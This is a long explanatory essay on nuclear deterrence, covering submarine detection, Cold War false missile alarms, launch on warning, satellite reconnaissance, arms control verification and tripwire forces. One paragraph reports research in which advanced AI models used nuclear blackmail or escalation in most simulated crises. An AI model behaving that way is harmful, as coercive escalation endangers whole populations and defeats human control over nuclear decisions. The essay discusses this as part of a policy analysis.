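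A slower submarine would be harder to detect, since halving its speed cuts the expected signal to about a quarter. Wider waters are a bigger problem because they need more detectors. Hallsjö estimated that covering the 800-kilometre gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain with similar performance would take about 133 detectors, or more than 2.6 million tonnes of liquid. About 80 would give noticeably weaker results. Nobody has built such a barrier, and he describes his figures as an upper bound for submarines that make no effort to avoid it. Even a working barrier would reveal only that a submarine had passed, not where it went afterwards.

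### Finding everything at once

A disarming strike has to succeed against nearly every target within minutes. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would destroy all ten only about 60 percent of the time, and a submarine that escaped might carry as many as 200 warheads. If the enemy also had 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the attacker would destroy all the submarines and launchers about 22 percent of the time.

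These figures assume that failures are independent. If one AI system locates all the targets, a single flaw could make it miss many of them at once. The attacker also could not rehearse the strike, because a realistic test against another country's forces might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asked whether a president would simply trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

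How sure the president must be that an attack would succeed depends on the expected loss from waiting. With the values used earlier and no doubt about who attacked, retaliation deters as long as the chance s that enough forces survive is above 2 percent, so an attacker would have to be 98 percent sure of success. But suppose the attacker fears a 20 percent chance of being struck first, with a loss of 100, and believes that attacking would prevent this. Waiting then has an expected loss of 20. Attacking has an expected loss of 50s − 1, which is smaller whenever s is below 42 percent, so the attacker would need to be only 58 percent sure. In a crisis, a government could therefore decide to attack using sensors it would consider far too unreliable in peacetime.

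### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, more than physics, has prevented disarming strikes. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and interceptors for any missiles that survived. Its rival would still pay the old prices for countermeasures.

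Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending and administration another 21 to 22 percent, and most of this was desk work that AI might do. Even if both became free, the companies would still have 31 to 51 percent of their present costs, a twofold or threefold saving. For a tenfold saving, the cost of producing and launching the rockets would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. He argues that much of production and launch is also desk work, and that components carry large design and testing costs. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Large savings are therefore plausible, but a tenfold saving across whole weapons systems remains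 a guess.

Whether better weapons and sensors undo the stalemate depends on timing as much as cost. Winter-Levy expects rivals to respond as new systems appear, as they did throughout the Cold War, and many of their responses would be cheap. Pimpale's scenario requires the leading country to build faster than its rival can adapt.

Fear of such a lead could do harm much sooner. Pimpale expects governments to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning if they doubt their ability to retaliate.

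## Detecting a launch and knowing who launched

A threat to retaliate deters only if the attacker expects the victim to know whom to strike. The factor a in the inequality represents this expectation. In the Cold War the victim would usually have known before the first warhead landed, because the sensors that gave warning of a missile also showed where it had come from. The warning also gave bombers time to take off and leaders time to reach an aircraft or a bunker.

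### From launch to impact

A long-range missile's engines burn for the first few minutes of flight, and infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust. The United States began operating such satellites in the early 1970s through the Defense Support Program. Once the engines stop, the warheads coast through space and give off too little heat for those satellites to track them. Ground radars then have to find the warheads as they rise above the horizon.

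Senators Hart and Goldwater described the sequence for the Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The table combines their account with warning times from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The ten-minute flight time is illustrative and assumes a submarine close to the coast.

| | Missile from a Soviet silo | Missile from a submarine near the American coast |
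|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the exhaust | shortly after launch | shortly after launch |
| Radar confirms an incoming object | about 15 minutes before impact | 3 to 7 minutes before impact |
| Impact | about 30 minutes after launch | about 10 minutes after launch |

While missiles were in flight, officers at four command posts would compare what they saw. The duty officers first held a *missile display conference*. If the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, thought there might be a threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and crews began preparing aircraft to escape. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one by the time the senators reported in October 1980.

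The president had only a small part of the half hour to decide whether to launch. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a decision to launch, so the president had to decide by about minute 23 to save them from a Soviet attack. Officials who relied on satellites alone had about 20 minutes to assess the warning and make the decision, but waiting for radar left them about eight. Against missiles from a nearby submarine, radar confirmation would probably come too late to launch anything except aircraft already on alert.

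### Why two kinds of sensor

Infrared satellites can mistake other sources of heat or light for a missile's exhaust, and radars can mistake other objects for missiles. In October 1960, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, a new radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles after detecting the Moon as it rose over Norway.

Both kinds of sensor are much less likely to be wrong at once than either is alone. Suppose satellites and radars each produce ten convincing false alarms a year, at random times, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. A radar alarm overlaps a given satellite alarm only if it starts less than ten minutes before or after the satellite alarm starts, which is a 20-minute window in a year of 525,600 minutes. The expected number of overlaps is therefore 10 × 10 × 20/525,600, or about 0.004 a year, which is roughly one every 260 years.

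This assumes that the two kinds of sensor are independent. The sensors themselves nearly were, but most of their data passed through NORAD's computers on the way to the other command posts, so a fault there could produce false warning of an entire attack. As a partial remedy, the satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts, which let officers compare the raw data with NORAD's version.

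### Working out who fired

It would have been clear at once who launched an attack from land. Silos do not move, so exhaust over a Soviet missile field could plausibly have come only from a Soviet missile. A coasting warhead also follows a predictable path, so a radar that tracks part of the path can be used to calculate the launch area and the target. Besides, only the two superpowers had intercontinental missiles until China fielded its first in the early 1980s. And an attack would most likely have come during a confrontation over somewhere like Berlin, when Washington would have had little doubt about who had a motive.

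Submarines weakened this reasoning. Sensors can locate a missile rising from the middle of the Atlantic, but a launch point in international waters doesn't identify the country that fired it. In the early 1960s each superpower could still identify the other by elimination. Britain began patrols with Polaris missiles in 1968, and France began its own missile submarine patrols a few years later. A Soviet leader facing a missile from the North Atlantic then had to consider three possible senders, all members of the same alliance.

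An event in September 1979 suggests how hard attribution at sea could be. An American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash like that of a nuclear explosion somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A White House panel of scientists thought the flash was probably not nuclear, while many intelligence analysts thought it was and suspected Israel or South Africa. The American government has never publicly settled the question.

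### Catalytic war

A *catalytic war* is one that a third party provokes between two others. Schelling mentioned a case of this by Arthur Lee Burns. Suppose that during a Soviet-American crisis a third country's submarine destroys one American port. The crisis would make the Soviet Union the obvious suspect, so the context that usually helps identify an attacker would point to the wrong country.

A third country's plan to start a war between the superpowers with a single missile has weaknesses. A real Soviet first strike would need to hit hundreds of targets within minutes, so a lone missile should look odd. A victim with secure forces can also spend days investigating before it retaliates. If the superpowers discovered who had launched the missile, both would be enraged at the third country. If they didn't and went to war, the fallout might still reach that country.

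Both superpowers took the danger seriously enough to negotiate about it. During the SALT talks in 1970, the Soviet delegation proposed joint action against any third country that launched a provocative attack. American officials saw this as directed at China and declined. In September 1971 the two governments signed a more modest agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if an accident or unauthorized act might lead to a nuclear explosion. In 1976 they added an agreement on urgent "NUCFLASH" messages, which the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) made public. But neither side built its forces around the danger, and both worried far more about each other and their own equipment.

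### How often the alarm sounded

Hart and Goldwater counted the American conferences over 18 months.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with natural phenomena, harmless launches and changes to the sensors. Officers had to consider a possible threat about every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in early 1980.

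Real objects caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit for a submarine missile. Colonel William Odom, who took the Pentagon's call at four in the morning, wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

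On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack, meant for testing NORAD's computers, appeared on the live displays. According to a later National Security Archive posting, the displays showed 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president aboard.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum that accompanies Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at the Pentagon and at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within a minute that the evidence conflicted. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found none. By Brown's account, the officers dismissed the threat in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical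 Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

Accounts also differ about how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown's account is closer in time to the event, though he had reason to reassure the president.

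General Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers, however, reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape.

In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent circuit caused three false alarms in ten days. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit changed some of the zeros to twos. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to react.

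The second alarm began at 2:26 in the morning on 3 June, when SAC's display showed two submarine missiles and then 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the sequence, counted from the first false figure:

- In less than 2 minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- After 6 minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars.
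- After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had all "already impacted".
- After 32 minutes, officers ended the threat assessment conference, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

The duty officers suspected an error from the start. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers differed between command posts, and the sequence made no sense as an attack. NORAD was slow to find the fault because its display received data by another route and never showed the false figures. On 6 June, engineers ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the cause, and the error returned. A program installed to catch it did not work in time, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

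The best-known story from these years comes from Robert Gates, who heard it from his former boss Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski had let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Gates linked the story to the alarm of November 1979, but the hour fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better.

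The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, three weeks after its air force shot down a South Korean airliner. Satellites indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, was responsible for reporting an attack, not ordering a launch. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later said he had reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system because it had been rushed into service. Ground radars detected no missiles in the following minutes. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered the alarm. Much of what we know comes from Petrov's interviews because the Soviet records remain closed.

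On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. One such missile could have begun a larger attack by exploding high above Russia and blinding the radars. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radars showed the rocket heading away from Russia. It was a scientific rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was, since Russia was on fairly good terms with the United States and Yeltsin may have been dramatizing it.

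Hart and Goldwater concluded that the alarms of June 1980 had brought the United States nowhere near war, because people had caught the computer's errors. The documents support this conclusion for both alarms. But Brown called the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan objected that the officers had been lucky. If a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, they might have launched the bombers or done worse. Soviet sensors might then have detected the bombers, creating the kind of reciprocal alarm Schelling feared. When journalists asked an American official about such a chain reaction, he could say only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

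A short calculation with invented numbers supports Sagan. Suppose that in a quiet year the chance of a Soviet attack is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm that passes every check is 1 in 100. An alarm that passes every check then has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. Suppose also that in a week of severe crisis the chance of attack rises to 1 in 100. The chance of a false alarm in any one week is about 1 in 5,200, so an alarm that week would be about 98 percent likely to be real. A president would be right to take it far more seriously, but launching in response would still carry a 2 percent risk of starting a nuclear war because of a false alarm.

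### Launch on warning

That risk matters most under *launch on warning*, firing in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects missiles better than hardening their silos does, because the missiles are gone when the incoming warheads arrive. In 1970 Brown, then a member of the SALT delegation, thought it could make an attack on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. As Defense Secretary he supported adding a version of it to the war plan.

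Critics of launching missiles on warning of an attack began with the fact that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be called back. According to a National Security Council study written around 1960, it was essential not to launch them on a false alarm. A witness later recalled McNamara telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called the practice "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.

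Odom added military objections in 1979. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the missile fields were under attack. He also thought the planned targets made little sense, since the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that had already fired. The explosions of these missiles might also destroy American warheads arriving in a second wave.

A directive by President Reagan tried to keep the deterrent effect of launch on warning without committing the United States to it. The United States would not "rely on" launch on warning irrevocably, but would leave Soviet planners very unsure how it might respond. This policy makes sense only if leaders can decline to fire. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of the posture, recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and argued that the option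 had weakened the safeguards against acting on a false alarm.

For the United States, the case against launch on warning is stronger than the case for it, because launching on warning would save only the land-based missiles, while the submarines could wait for proof of an attack. The case against it is less clear for a country that has few submarines at sea or fears losing its command posts. Soviet planners at first considered their warning systems too poor for a quick launch, but Blair thought the option later became central to their posture. President Putin's remarks in 2018 strongly suggest that it is still central to Russia's posture.

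### AI in warning and command

In 1979, the Soviet Union created VRYAN, an early computerized warning program that combined military, political and economic indicators to estimate the risk of an American first strike, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Its estimates could be no better than the indicators officials chose and the reports they fed into it.

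The main argument for using AI in missile warning is that it could give leaders more time to decide during a missile's half-hour flight. Software that combines satellite and radar data in seconds might leave the president 15 minutes to think instead of five. It might also be trained to distinguish sunlit clouds from missile exhaust, or to detect immediately that two command posts were receiving different numbers.

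The designers of an AI system would have to train it on simulations, because there has been no real mass attack. The false data in November 1979 were themselves a simulation of an attack, so a system trained on such data might have confidently identified them as an attack. The officers who caught the errors relied on separate displays and on a sense of what an enemy would plausibly do. Those checks worked because they were independent. An AI system that combined all the data could remove that independence, and officers who saw only its conclusion would have less reason to doubt it.

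Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that in research at King's College London, advanced AI models used nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 percent of simulated crises. This is a reason not to let a model choose a response. It is one of the weaker arguments against using AI in warning, because it provides little evidence about whether a model could recognize a missile.

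Adoption in American nuclear operations appears slow. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) write that it is "taking a back seat" while the Pentagon concentrates on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as one area of progress.

So far, governments have agreed only on the principle that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. The principle does not cover warning, so giving a president five minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would satisfy it. Compliance is also hard to verify because satellites cannot photograph software. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems, but Pravda.Ru reports that no nuclear-armed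 state supported it.

In November 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that American, Russian and Chinese officials were discussing a joint statement on AI in nuclear command before their leaders' summit in Shenzhen, but the leaders did not announce one. The text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the declaration set out no steps for managing nuclear risks. The three governments have yet to set a date for the dialogue.

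## Reconnaissance satellites and knowledge of the other side's arsenal

Infrared satellites could detect a missile attack within minutes, but they could not show how many missiles remained on the ground. American officials in the 1950s had no reliable way to count Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union barred foreigners from most of its territory, and citizens who spoke to visitors risked trouble with the secret police. A government that cannot count its adversary's weapons cannot judge how many of its own would survive a first strike, so it tends to plan for the largest threat it finds plausible.

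### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In 1955 a Soviet air display made the Soviet bomber fleet look much larger to American observers than it was. In response, the US Air Force expanded its own fleet to a peak of more than 2,500 bombers. By 1960 photographs from the U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, had shown that there was no "bomber gap".

The CIA (1975) traces the American controversy over a feared "missile gap" to 1957, when the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile and then launched the first two artificial satellites. American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. Their estimates of the Soviet force in 1961 fell as the evidence improved.

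| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missile launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | about 50 |

In early September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies' estimates of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department. Historians usually put the true number at about four, not counting the launch pads at the test range.

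Much of the new evidence came from Corona, a series of American photographic satellites. Each dropped its exposed film in a capsule, and an aircraft caught the capsule by its parachute over the Pacific. The first film, recovered in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. But the CIA credits agents and intercepted communications, as well as photographs, with ending the controversy.

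Even then, the agencies had not searched the whole country. In the September estimate, which the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* reprints, they claimed good coverage of just over half the areas where intercontinental missiles were most likely to be. Two of the five confirmed or possible sites were in places nobody had suspected. The upper figure of 25 allowed for launchers the agencies had missed. The new evidence also confirmed a large threat to Europe from 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers.

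Bird and Bird conclude in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the real missile gap had favoured the United States. By the time Washington knew this, it had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. McNamara admitted in his 1967 San Francisco speech that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

Better information did not immediately make both sides safer. Secrecy had protected the Soviet Union while its force was weak, because an American president who feared 100 Soviet missiles would hesitate to attack. American officials examined a first strike during the Berlin crisis, and it looked feasible partly because they had discovered how few missiles the Soviets had. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American superiority, and Khrushchev knew his bluff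 had failed.

### How both sides came to accept the satellites

The Soviet Union had always treated aerial photography as spying. In 1955 it rejected Eisenhower's proposal that each side let the other's aircraft fly over its territory. After it shot down a U-2 and captured the pilot in May 1960, Khrushchev used the affair to break up a summit in Paris.

Satellites were harder to object to than spy planes. Sputnik had crossed dozens of countries in 1957 without their permission, and few governments had protested. A satellite carried no pilot to put on trial, and the Soviet Union could not yet shoot one down. The United States also said almost nothing about its satellites, which spared Khrushchev a public humiliation.

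In 1962 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to ban spying from space. It dropped the demand the next year, after its own photographic satellites had begun to work. Both governments now had satellites to lose, but both also developed anti-satellite weapons. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that military satellites gave each side unprecedented information about the other and ended the ignorance of the early Cold War.

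### Limiting what cameras could count

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. In 1972 the first SALT agreement limited offensive missiles without inspections.

The change was possible partly because the negotiators had switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers. A photograph could show a silo or a submarine but not how many spare missiles were in a warehouse. The agreement therefore limited the United States to 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union to about 1,618, and set separate ceilings for submarines and their missile tubes.

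*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the different outcomes in 1964 and 1972 to better satellites. That is part of the explanation, but a freeze in 1964 would also have locked in a large American lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States, so it had less reason to refuse a freeze.

The 1972 agreement and the ABM Treaty contained the same three rules about verification:

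- Each side would check compliance by *national technical means*, the treaty term for a state's own satellites and sensors.
- Neither would interfere with the other's national technical means.
- Neither would use deliberate concealment to impede verification.

The phrase avoided the word "satellite", and no American president publicly confirmed that the United States photographed other countries from space until Carter in 1978. The third rule did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, which left room for argument. When American crews put shelters over Minuteman silos to protect fresh concrete from the weather, Soviet officials complained that the shelters blocked their view. The United States later made the shelters smaller.

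Counting launchers did not limit warheads. If a country replaced 1,000 single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried three each, it gained 2,000 warheads without adding any silos. SALT II dealt with this through a counting rule. If one side had tested a type of missile with ten warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying ten. The other side could observe the tests with its own sensors.

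Mobile missiles were harder still to monitor by satellite. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile carried on a truck that could move at night and hide. To verify a ban on such missiles, the United States would have to check that the factories had stopped making them.

### What an inspector might learn

Governments rarely let inspectors go everywhere, though doing so could in principle solve any verification problem. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a *transparency–security trade-off*, in which information sufficient to verify a limit may also help an attacker. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its fuel and guards are.

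Their model has one state that could secretly arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to later gains, an agreement without inspections can hold if

[q + d(1 − q)] × V ≥ qB − c

where

- q is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period,
- d is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded,
- V is the total value that the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war,
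- B is what the new weapons would gain for the cheater, compared with having no agreement,
- c is the cost of the effort.

The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The left side is the chance of detection multiplied by V, the most the cheater can lose, because V is the entire reward available for compliance.

Suppose V = 10, q = 0.2, B = 40 and c = 2. Cheating is then worth 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6. The left side is 2 + 8d, which reaches 6 when d = 0.5, so the agreement holds if satellites detect at least half of all efforts. If they detect only 30 percent, the left side is 4.4, which is less than 6, and the agreement fails.

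Inspectors might raise d to 1. But the inspected state can still expel them and then arm, which is worth 6 to it, so it must get at least 6 of the 10. That leaves at most 4 for the watching state. If the inspectors' findings would let that state gain more than 4 by breaking the agreement and attacking or racing ahead, no division of the 10 satisfies both states. Both governments can foresee this, so they never sign.

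Counting silos and submarines gave an attacker unusually little help. A photograph of a silo shows its position, but this was of little use while warheads were inaccurate. Submarines are large and slow to build, so satellites can count them at shipyards and in port, but the count does not reveal where they are at sea.

Now that warheads are more accurate, a picture of a silo taken to verify a treaty can also guide an attack. The problem was always severe for mobile missiles, because a verification system that tracked every launcher would have made them easy to destroy.

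The United States first proposed to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles through inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realized that the same terms would give Soviet inspectors access to American stealth technology and radar factories. Critics mocked the proposal for opening even civilian factories, such as cereal plants, to Soviet inspection.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let American inspectors watch the gate of one Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors watch the gate of one American plant. The Soviet factory made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. The second stages differed, so an X-ray scanner at the gate measured that stage without revealing the rest of the design.

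Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern elsewhere. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but Britain resisted inspections of its other forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though, by Coe and Vaynman's account, it had nothing to hide. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that organized his personal security while the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

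The theory is better at explaining which weapons governments limited than when they agreed to limit them. By 1986 Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide disorganization. The real military risk of inspections may have changed little between the failed talks of 1983 and the treaty of 1987. Vaynman's later book argues that political changes such as a new leader can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power between the talks and the treaty fits that argument.

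### Do satellites prevent attacks?

The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested whether countries with reconnaissance satellites suffer fewer attacks, using records of satellite ownership and military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they report that satellite owners were significantly less likely to be attacked in major disputes, after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They don't state the size of the effect there, so "significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation.

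Satellites may reduce the risk of war by making surprise attacks harder. An attacker that has to mass tanks knows the other side is watching and may give up the plan. A defender that is less afraid of surprise also has less reason to strike first.

This is weaker evidence about nuclear deterrence than it may seem. Few countries owned such satellites for most of the period, and the first three, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, also had nuclear weapons. Those weapons might explain some of the difference, but they are not among the controls that Early and Gartzke name in the summary. A missile attack also needs much less visible preparation than an invasion. Corona's film took days to reach analysts, and pictures of Soviet preparations to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968 arrived after the invasion. American satellites did not send images in near real time until the end of 1976. Before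 then, their main contribution was counting weapons, and the study does not test how that affected stability.

The war in Ukraine was a hard case for the theory. Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority in January 2022 that satellites had made it impossible for Russia to hide its build-up, and that the size of the invasion Russia would need without surprise might make Putin hesitate. He invaded the next month. The theory is about probabilities, so one failure does not refute it, and Gartzke and Early argued afterwards that satellite images were helping Ukrainian soldiers prepare their defences. But the images could not show what Putin intended, and many governments that looked at the same ones before the invasion disagreed about it.

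### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites could check the number of missiles and bombers fairly well. To verify the number of warheads, the two governments exchanged data on their forces, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design.

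Most of this had stopped years earlier. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the exchange of data ended that year. American officials later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024, but they were confident that it had not exceeded the limit by much. Their report is a fair indication of how well a government can verify warhead numbers without inspectors.

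New START's expiry ended its limits on American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, along with its ban on interfering with satellites and on concealing forces from them. Each government can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers, and see when it builds more. Even private researchers can do some of this. In 2021 they used commercial satellite images to find China's new silo fields, with roughly 300 silos in all, but could not tell how many held missiles.

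Satellites reveal much less about warheads. The Minuteman III was designed to carry three, but under New START each of the 400 deployed missiles carried one. Putting three on half of them would add 400 warheads without any new silos. The work would take many months, and Russian analysts might notice unusual traffic at the bases, but they could not photograph the warheads under the nose cones. They would probably have to assume the worst, as American officials did in the 1950s.

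No treaty has replaced New START. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that a replacement is difficult partly because a government that looks eager for arms control may face demands for concessions in other disputes. It also reports that some Russian officials would rather withhold a new agreement as leverage in negotiations over Ukraine.

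## Making the threat to retaliate believable

Counting an adversary's missiles does not show whether it would fire them. *Credibility* is how likely an adversary thinks it is that the other side would carry out its threat. In the inequality, it determines w, the chance of retaliation. Once an attack has happened, retaliating may gain nothing. This weakened the American threat to retaliate for an attack on American cities only a little, because Soviet leaders could not rule out revenge. It was much harder to believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over another country's city.

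### Berlin and extended deterrence

*Extended deterrence* means threatening retaliation to protect an ally. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe against a Soviet army that seemed much stronger than NATO's, and this probably meant using nuclear weapons first. Once Soviet weapons could reach American cities, keeping that promise would put those cities at risk even though nobody had yet attacked the United States. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris" (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*). France built its own nuclear force. According to *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), there were also serious proposals to give West Germany direct control over NATO nuclear weapons, since Germans would be more likely to use them against an army invading Germany.

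The American promise to defend its allies was hardest to believe in West Berlin, which lay more than 150 kilometres inside East Germany. Around 20 Soviet divisions surrounded the garrison of about 11,000 American, British and French soldiers, which could not have held the city for long. The garrison served as a *tripwire*, a force whose destruction would draw its government into the war. Soviet leaders had more reason to believe that an American president would react to the deaths of thousands of American soldiers than that he would fight for Berliners alone.

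Slantchev adds that such troops also worked like a pane of glass, which a burglar cannot get through without breaking it. They helped against *salami tactics*, in which an aggressor makes a series of gains, each too small to justify a war. The Soviet Union might send advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train with them, then a division to deal with border incidents, and then close the roads to West Berlin. But it would have had to launch a large-scale attack on American soldiers to take the city itself.

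The tripwire force in West Berlin protected only the western half of the city. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961 on its own side of the line, and the Western governments did not try to stop it. Kennedy sent about 1,500 more soldiers along the motorway to West Berlin, which strengthened the commitment to defend it.

Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small forces do not deter well, because an attacker can seize its objective before help arrives and the deaths of a few soldiers need not draw a government into war. West Berlin survived for four decades with a small garrison, but this does not clearly refute their argument, because more than 200,000 other American troops were stationed in Europe and Soviet leaders may never have intended to take the city by force.

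### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling offered a way to make such commitments believable without pretending that a president would calmly choose a nuclear war. A leader who says that he *may* retaliate admits that he has a choice, and his adversary will expect him to choose safety. The threat is more believable if the outcome is partly out of his control. In a crisis, officers can misread an order or believe a false alarm. Governments decide quickly on poor evidence, and the decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. A leader can therefore make a believable threat by taking steps that raise the risk of a war neither side wants, without threatening to start one deliberately.

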